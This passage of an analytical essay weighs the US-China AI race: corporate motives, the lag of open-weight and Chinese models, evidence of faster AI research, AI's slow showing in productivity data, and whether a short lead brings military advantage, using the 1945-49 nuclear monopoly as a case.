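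Members of Congress also cite the AI race to support policies that have little in common. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) lists construction, government purchasing, promotion of American products abroad and export controls. Anthropic and Nvidia both said they wanted to protect America's lead when they took opposite positions on the H20 chip, with Anthropic in favor of restricting it and Nvidia in favor of selling it. The government restricted the chip a month after Anthropic's request, but by July it had sided with Nvidia.

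Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. For example, investors build data centers because they believe that AI needs ever more compute, and the construction then seems to confirm that belief. Liu and Widder compared what officials and the public wrote about DeepSeek. This comparison can reveal the pattern, but not how many of the decisions on spending and restrictions governments would have made anyway.

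### What an interest proves

Abiri thinks the case for deregulation survives because it serves companies and politicians. But he argues against it by asking whether technological leads last, whether regulation slows companies down, and whether moving faster makes a country safer. He is right not to rely on motives, because a company can profit from a true claim.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the point more exact. When a company makes a claim, the odds that the claim is true should change as follows:

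new odds = old odds × P(company makes the claim if it is true) / P(company makes the claim if it is false)

Suppose Nvidia would be 95 percent likely to call export controls a failure if they had failed, and 90 percent likely to do so if they had worked. Its statement would then raise the odds that the controls failed by a factor of only 1.06. That makes the statement almost useless as evidence of failure, but it is not evidence that the controls worked. Now suppose a company would argue against its own interest 30 percent of the time if the claim were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. Its statement would raise the odds that the claim is true sixfold. These percentages are invented, and the second case assumes that the company is well informed, since a sincere company can still be wrong.

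Anthropic has taken some positions that cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies worldwide, and it later estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. It also kept supporting chip controls after Nvidia, which opposes them, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Amodei's proposals to slow frontier AI development would limit Anthropic as well as its competitors.

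Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. They would make other companies adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. A rule can also help a large company even if it costs the company money. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, but a start-up with $100 million in revenue spends half. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in front. Limits on chip sales to China hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors and cost Anthropic no sales, since it doesn't sell chips.

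Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favorably to the slowdown proposal, which is evidence against the theory that it helps only Anthropic. But Altman, Musk and the head of Anthropic all run large companies that might welcome higher barriers to newcomers. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a related accusation by Huang that some companies use safety arguments to get regulation that favors them. He may be right, though his own company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI development.

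### Telling conviction from strategy

The most useful evidence would come from cases where a company's interests conflict with its stated beliefs. If Anthropic fell behind and still wanted everyone to slow down, its position would be hard to explain as a way to protect a lead. Another sign would be a company's willingness to accept oversight it cannot control. Amodei has offered outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic. Karpf expects these evaluators to depend on the industry for pay and future jobs, and argues that the industry captures such monitors unless the government enforces their work, as it does with bank supervisors. A company that feared its own technology should be willing to accept inspectors backed by legal powers and penalties.

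Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells governments can help show whether its policy arguments are strategic. Karpf reports that Anthropic, ahead of its share sale, has been promoting a potential market of $30 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces in a year. No company could earn anything close to that unless AI spread through nearly every industry. A company can expect both a decisive frontier lead and an enormous market without contradiction. But a prospectus must disclose serious risks, and American law punishes companies for misleading investors. If Anthropic described a danger in its policy papers but played it down in its prospectus, that would suggest its warnings were strategic. Internal emails would be better evidence, but outsiders usually see them only after a lawsuit or a leak.

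Meta has already faced a version of this test. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) linked open models to American leadership, and in 2025 Meta called them essential to winning. But in April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, then its strongest model, without letting anyone download the weights. By August it was promoting open models again. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking the government to remove "the hurdles that make it harder for American open source models to compete". The argument for open models may be correct, but Meta did not follow it when it had a model it wanted to keep for itself.

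## How long a frontier lead lasts and whether it grows

Companies have reasons to exaggerate or play down America's lead in AI, but anyone can check it by giving the same tests to models from different countries and comparing when each country's models first reached a given score. If leads compound, as the lead-centric framing holds, the gap should widen as AI does more of the research. The gap should stay at a few months or shrink, even while the leader speeds up, if knowledge spreads as easily as many on the diffusion-centric side expect.

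### The size of the gap

Raschka measured how far Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind by finding the first public closed model that had scored at least as high. That was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when a follower releases a better model, so it depends heavily on the date of measurement.

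The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over many days. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. The average gap was four months. The test is lenient because it counts a plausible tie as catching up. When Epoch required a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

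The gap in points supports the longer estimate. In the same period the best open-weight model was 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The conversion is

months behind = 12 × points behind / points gained per year

which gives 12 × 8 / 14, or almost seven months.

Some open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo, are not Chinese. When Epoch AI compared models by country instead, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

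In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the cybersecurity scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched closed models from almost seven months earlier.

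AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would repeat the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, including Claude Mythos Preview, had made in April. In September, Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months earlier.

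### Whether the gap has a trend

| Open-weight models compared with closed ones | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, average | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index, average | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| British hacking tests | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| British hacking tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lag at release, Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
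| Lag at release, DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Lag at release, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Lag at release, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

The general index shows a slightly wider gap, the hacking tests show a narrower one, and the individual releases show no clear direction. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks record-setting open models and shows that their lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and has more recently been about two to three and a half months. The choice of starting date therefore matters a great deal, as does the choice of test. SPAR (2026) found that the gap between the United States and China varied almost fivefold across metrics.

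People have repeatedly read too much into the latest results. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after Kimi K3's release in July 2026, three months after the US government's testing center had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Raschka later put the gap at 95 days, so the headline was premature. A few weeks before the Axios article, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) had extrapolated the shrinking gap on one benchmark to zero, while warning that one benchmark was not the whole picture. On the predicted day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

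It is easy to make the same mistake with the figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which favors open software, estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The open models are 4.4 months behind, or 0.8 of a doubling. If both rates held, they would gain about 0.075 of a doubling a month and catch up in 11 months, but nothing in the longer record suggests that the rates will hold.

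The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024. It has since risen more than twice as fast, so a one-month lag now means a proportionally larger gap in points.

### How followers catch up

Followers spend far less on compute than the leader, so it is more surprising that the lag is short than that it persists. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Followers make up for having less compute in several ways, each of which depends on something the leader or its government can partly control.

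Followers copy leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Copying works best when the leader publishes. But a follower that knows the method still has to get it working and then train a model, which might take another three months. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still need trial and error despite copying. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work.

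The United States currently has the advantage in hiring AI researchers, which depends on pay and on where researchers want to live. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Training on a leader's answers, known as distillation, probably helps followers most. According to Epoch's newsletter, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. The newsletter's guess is that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one. Distillation requires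 access to the leader's best models, and a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

Chinese companies also build on one another's work. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports an explanation heard in China, that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other companies close the remaining gap with further training. On this account, much of the industry would suffer if DeepSeek stopped releasing its weights.

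Any given level of AI ability gets cheaper to reach over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A follower can therefore reach last year's frontier for much less than the leader paid, provided it can get chips, which export controls try to prevent.

Copying, distilling and waiting for lower costs can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. The closer a follower gets, the less it has left to copy, which would explain why the lag stays at several months. The leader may also have an advantage that followers can't copy. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Closed developers have many more paying customers than open ones, and that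 revenue also pays for the next model.

### Why the public gap may be misleading

Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the best ones answer nearly everything correctly. If the leader scores 99 percent and the follower 97, a large lead can look small because the test doesn't measure whether the leader could do something much harder. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, therefore compares open and closed models period by period, using the tests that mattered at the time.

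A follower's benchmark scores may also overstate how useful its models are. Epoch reports evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. SPAR found that developers' own scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies, so the problem isn't simply that Chinese companies inflate their results.

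AISI did not, however, tune the open models for its tests, so its results may slightly understate their ability. The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, one long attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable. A cheap model can make up part of its disadvantage on work that allows many attempts.

Unreleased models are the biggest unknown. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). If an American company's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, and a Chinese company with no better unreleased model is three months behind that public one,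 the real lead is nine months. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but nobody outside them knows how good those are.

Withholding models also slows followers, since they can't distill a model without access to it. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, the gap between released models would shrink to nothing as Chinese companies caught up with the last American release, while the actual lead might be growing.

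### Evidence that research is speeding up

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed unaided 46 percent of the research tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

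The formula for partly automated work gives a rough estimate of the overall speedup. If those tasks were typical of all research and the agents did them ten times faster than people, research as a whole would have gone 1.3 times faster in March and 1.7 times faster in October. The tasks are probably not typical, because researchers choose what to delegate, and deciding which question to study takes more than an afternoon.

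OpenAI has also released data on pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure is loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in a test text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes these data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure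 of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes the same general point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and publishes Anthropic's loss curve.

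The Epoch Capabilities Index includes the effects of reinforcement learning, and it shows less acceleration. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. Yet Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers see a break in OpenAI's loss data but not in Epoch's index or in one of their own. To explain the gap, they hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning. Capability tests may also be missing some of the progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

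Skeptics on the forum LessWrong doubt that AI caused the acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem. The turn in the loss curve coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research arriving at once. If so, some of the speedup was a one-time gain from clearing a backlog.

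The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about Epoch's index in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. If AI were compounding its own progress, one company should eventually speed up twice. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models, including some unreleased ones, and thinks it fits a jump with the first Mythos model followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, which would be a moderate acceleration.

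These are forum comments on a handful of data points, and gw does not claim to have proved the case, but they offer ordinary explanations that anyone who argues for compounding has to rule out. None of the data cover Chinese companies, which also use AI agents for research, and the lead in months does not grow if both sides speed up equally.

### Researchers, chips and waiting

People who expect a rapid takeoff disagree with those who don't about what limits research once AI can supply the researchers. Experiments take up most of the compute that AI companies buy, according to Epoch's newsletter. Some are also slow, and adding researchers doesn't shorten a three-month training run.

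Suppose *L* is the amount of research labor, human and AI, and *K* is the compute available for experiments, both set at 1 today. If clever researchers can largely make up for missing experiments, the speed of research might be

√(*L* × *K*)

and a hundredfold increase in labor would make research ten times faster. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, a better formula is

2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*)

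and the same increase in labor would not quite double the speed. Both formulas are simplifications, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. AI could stretch a fixed supply of compute by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. However, results from small experiments don't always hold in large models.

If a follower country has the same hundredfold increase in AI labor as the leader but a tenth of the compute, the leader's research is about three times as fast as the follower's under the first formula and about ten times as fast under the second. A shortage of experiments therefore makes an explosion in AI research less likely but an advantage in chips more valuable, so someone who rejects the idea of a rapid takeoff could still have a good reason to support chip controls.

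### What to watch in 2027

So far in 2026, leading American companies seem to have sped up without increasing their lead over followers' public models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was shorter than Kimi K3's. This is evidence against the claim that the lead is already compounding, but it covers only public models and a few months.

Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms, partly discovered by AI, could come as early as 2027. The lead-centric side would have much better evidence if the best Chinese models then tested a year or more behind the best American ones on private tests, compared with an average lag of seven months since 2023. It would also gain support if outside evaluators found that American companies' internal models were getting steadily further ahead of their public ones. The diffusion-centric side would have better evidence if Chinese models stayed three to seven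 months behind through a year in which Washington tightened its chip rules and American companies withheld more of their models.

A wider gap would still have two possible causes, because China may be losing access to chips just as AI takes over more research. Comparing Chinese companies with American developers of open-weight models could help show which cause is responsible. If Amazon, which can buy all the chips it wants, also fell further behind Anthropic and OpenAI, the more likely cause would be compounding research. A shortage of chips would be more likely if only the Chinese companies fell behind.

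## How fast AI capability becomes economic output

A frontier lead of a few months is worth most to a country that can turn a better model into output within those months. If diffusion is slow, AI should already be bringing large gains on single tasks and smaller gains in whole companies, but should barely show in national statistics for years. If diffusion is fast, output and employment should respond within a few years of the models becoming capable. Investment is a poorer test because it should rise early in both cases. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), points out that heavy spending on a general-purpose technology usually comes years before any measurable gain in productivity.

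### Programming, from first draft to release

Programmers adopted AI early, and their tools record each stage of their work. A programmer saves code in batches called commits, then submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for review. Once the team has approved enough changes, it packages them into a release that users can install.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 a month to 44. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. Some of the increase had causes other than AI,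 and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by 46 percent.

Human reviewers could not keep up, even though each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main tool, grew from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The steady rate of reversals is reassuring, but it would not reflect bugs that nobody has found yet. The company put no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

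In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from the code they wrote to the software they released. Developers who adopted every generation of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as much code. They made 180 percent more commits, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

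Most of the difference disappeared in stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra reviewers. If both count equally, the next stage's output is

(½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

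Here *C* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both set to 1 before AI. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

Low use of new apps was another limit. The number of new apps has grown in most of the four marketplaces the researchers checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for some of the missing output.

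### A bottleneck, and what happens when it goes

Suppose an insurer takes ten hours to process a claim, and AI makes half of that work ten times faster. Those five hours shrink to half an hour, but the other five remain. The claim now takes 5.5 hours, so the whole process runs about 1.8 times faster. The table shows what happens as AI takes over the remaining steps with the same tenfold speedup.

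| Share of the work AI does ten times faster | Hours per claim | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5.5 | 1.8 times faster |
| 75 percent | 3.25 | 3.1 times faster |
| 90 percent | 1.9 | 5.3 times faster |
| 100 percent | 1 | 10 times faster |

Automating the last tenth of the work nearly doubles the speed, so small gains today could be followed by a very large gain later if AI keeps taking over steps. Someone who expects slow diffusion has to argue, as Narayanan does, that people will keep doing some of the steps for decades.

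The software company's experience supports both sides. Review became the bottleneck, as a believer in slow diffusion would expect, but within months AI was doing much of the reviewing.

### Call centers

Employment in the Philippine call center sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million workers, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. It grew even though call center work is mostly talking and typing, and so should be among the first kinds of work to lose jobs to AI. The same article reports that major American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home.

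AI may be helping offshore workers compete. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. The article also cites research finding that an early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 percent. Some of the support jobs that American companies cut may therefore have moved abroad instead of being automated.

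The Philippine total can't show whether hiring has slowed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, because about two thirds of the period came before the release. Employment is also an indirect measure of output. If AI made each worker 20 percent more productive and companies handled 10 percent more calls, output would rise by 10 percent but employment would fall by about 8 percent.

### Driverless cars

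Google began its driverless car project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo now gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week, and according to its own analyses, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But 17 years after the project began, driverless taxis operate in only a limited number of cities.

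One serious crash can stop a driverless car company's whole service. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco just after another car had struck her. It then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise paused driverless rides nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business. Regulators and the public judge a driverless car partly by its rare, strange mistakes, and the company has to find and fix those on real roads.

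Driverless cars are a good guide to how AI might spread in surgery or power grids, where a mistake can also kill someone, but a worse guide to how it might spread in office work. A company that wants AI to draft contracts does not have to buy a fleet of vehicles, and a lawyer can correct a bad draft before anyone signs it.

### Spending on AI and gains from using it

Headlines about AI and economic growth often mix two effects. Building data centers adds to demand straight away, even if nobody uses the AI productively, while using AI can raise output per worker.

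*AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a report that AI-related developments could be driving about a third of American growth. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) finds a much smaller effect from data center construction. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He estimates that spending on data centers and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, of which 1.3 percent of GDP is above the earlier trend. He assumes that three quarters of this extra spending goes to imports, which do not count toward GDP. The remaining quarter is about 0.3 percent of GDP, which is also the model's estimate of the overall effect. Including the rise in share prices brings the estimate to 0.6 percent.

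That estimate leaves out any gains from using AI. Furman thinks they have begun to appear, but calls them debatable and "not large".

### What the productivity figures show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures labor productivity as output per hour worked. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter alone. Growth in the previous three quarters must therefore have averaged only about 1.6 percent at an annual rate, so one good quarter is weak evidence of a lasting increase.

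Productivity growth in the latest year was also ordinary by recent standards. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 冯 (2026) reports Furman's calculation that productivity has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that period. That would be between 3 and 4 percent of the total growth of about 14 percent.

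Other economists find a similar or smaller effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI. In the same Yicai article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no AI effect in total factor productivity, which he thinks has fallen in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between the two, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses.

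Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that measured gains lagged behind the ones executives perceived. Executives may be noticing gains before they appear in the statistics, or they may be imagining them. National accounts have no separate line for AI, so any estimate of its contribution depends on a model. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, find that AI raises productivity in their main model. In that model, AI is also associated with a shift toward younger workers, whereas Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that companies are hiring fewer of them.

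The most suggestive number comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that output per worker rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of American workers. Data centers need few staff, so some of the jump may come from selling computing power to AI companies rather than from workers using AI.

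### Why forecasts differ tenfold

Economists can disagree enormously about the future while using the same method. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that share a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of work AI could affect × share of that worth automating × average cost saving

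Acemoglu estimated that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, that 23 percent of those will be profitable to do with AI within ten years, and that the average cost saving on them will be 14.4 percent. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. If the first two shares were 60 and 80 percent and the cost saving stayed the same, the gain would be about 7 percent. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is similar, at around 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7 percent over ten years.

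Acemoglu's 23 percent figure came from a study of computer vision, which was a reasonable source in early 2024 but is a poor guide to agents that can work through a task by themselves. Better models could raise both shares, and cheaper ones would make more of the work worth automating. The formula still leaves out the time companies need to reorganize, so it is better for estimating the size of the gain than its timing.

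### Whether agents make history a poor guide

Factory owners waited decades for the full benefit of electricity because they had to rebuild their factories around it. An AI agent can read the same documents and use the same software as the employee it helps or replaces, so offices may have to change much less to use it. Even so, Furman forecasts that American productivity growth will rise from 1.5 percent a year and settle at about 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

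The gains from coding tools have grown as the tools have become more independent. In randomized trials of early autocomplete, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that developers completed 26 percent more tasks. Among the GitHub developers, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, and adding both kinds of agent brought the increase to 30 percent. Each generation of tools has therefore had a larger effect on released software, though the gain is still modest.

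Old systems still limit how much AI raises output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated gain was only about 12 percent and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most large companies and ministries run on systems built long before 2022.

If agents do shorten the delay, the effect should appear first where people can easily check the work, undo mistakes and do everything on a computer. Software fits this description best, followed by customer support and parts of finance, law and consulting. AI companies' automation of their own research also fits. New companies should also pull ahead of established ones, because they can organize themselves around agents from the start.

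Soto and colleagues already track productivity in the industries most exposed to AI: information, finance, and professional and business services. It has grown faster there than elsewhere, but that was also true before generative AI. They would look for a widening of this gap as a sign of AI's effect, and as of July 2026 they had not found a clear increase.

### How far the evidence separates the two predictions

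So far the evidence fits slow diffusion better. Gains are large in coding, smaller in finished software and hard to find in national economic figures. The Philippine call center sector employs nearly twice as many people as it did in 2016, and driverless cars remain rare.

This is weaker evidence against a fast transition than it looks. Agents that can finish long tasks without help have existed for only about a year, and most of the Federal Reserve staff paper's analysis dates from June 2026, before AI development accelerated that summer. Both predictions allow for small national effects at this stage, so today's productivity figures provide little evidence for one over the other. They are evidence against the expectation that the chatbots of 2023 would transform the economy within three years.

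The figures should be much more informative by the end of 2028. If American productivity growth stays above 3 percent for two years, led by the industries most exposed to AI, that would be strong evidence for a fast transition, especially if companies outside the technology industry also produce more without hiring. If coding output multiplies again while national growth stays near 2 percent, the case for slow diffusion would be much stronger.

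The software company's engineers took ten months to double their output, in an industry well suited to AI and with no limit on spending. That is far quicker than the decades electrification took, but a country seven months behind at the frontier would have had an equally good model before the engineers had doubled their output.

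## Whether a short lead can bring lasting military or cyber advantage

Armed forces and intelligence agencies can use a new model without waiting for the economy to reorganize, so a lead too short to affect growth might still affect the balance of power. A short lead is decisive only if its holder can use it before others catch up and the result lasts after they do. This requires four conditions:

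- The capability is exclusive, so no rival can build, buy or steal it during the lead.
- The holder can use it fast.
- Countermeasures are weak, so rivals cannot protect themselves by other means.
- The effects are durable and survive the end of the lead.

The first three conditions determine how much time the holder has:

time for use = min(*L*, *C*) − *U*

Here *L* is the number of months until a rival has the same capability, *C* the number until the rival has a countermeasure, and *U* the number the holder needs to put the capability to use. Suppose a spy agency gets a tool six months before its rivals, its targets can protect themselves after four months, and the agency needs one month to prepare. It then has three months to use the tool, and any lasting advantage has to come from what it achieves in that time. If *U* is greater than either *L* or *C*, the lead ends before the holder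 can use it.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Yet in that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost 11 months. Historians give several reasons why the United States did not turn its monopoly into dominance.

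One is that the United States had too few bombs. It had two at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and a trained crew needed days to assemble each early bomb. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by themselves force a surrender. If 50 bombs were the minimum for a serious threat, *U* was about three years, which left the United States about one year to act.

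Another explanation is that the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In that case the countermeasure already existed, so *C* was zero and the United States never had time to use its lead.

American leaders may also have been unwilling to use their nuclear monopoly. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), traces a growing moral revulsion against the bomb that began with President Truman. Some officers and intellectuals wanted to attack or threaten the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted, but Truman never adopted their proposals. He may also have thought he had more time. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the monopoly to last up to 20 years, and in 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. The Soviets were faster than expected partly because spies had given them the design.

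David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American atomic monopoly made Stalin less willing to compromise, because he was determined not to seem intimidated.

These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for AI. If the main problem was a shortage of bombs, a weapon that its owner could copy in an afternoon might have brought dominance. If the main problem was reluctance to attack, such a weapon would have changed little for the United States, though it might have mattered more in the hands of another government. The shortage explains the early years well, but it is a weaker explanation for 1949, when the stockpile more than tripled and Truman showed no more interest in a preventive war. The monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but nobody can know whether Stalin would have ordered one.

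### When first users keep their advantage

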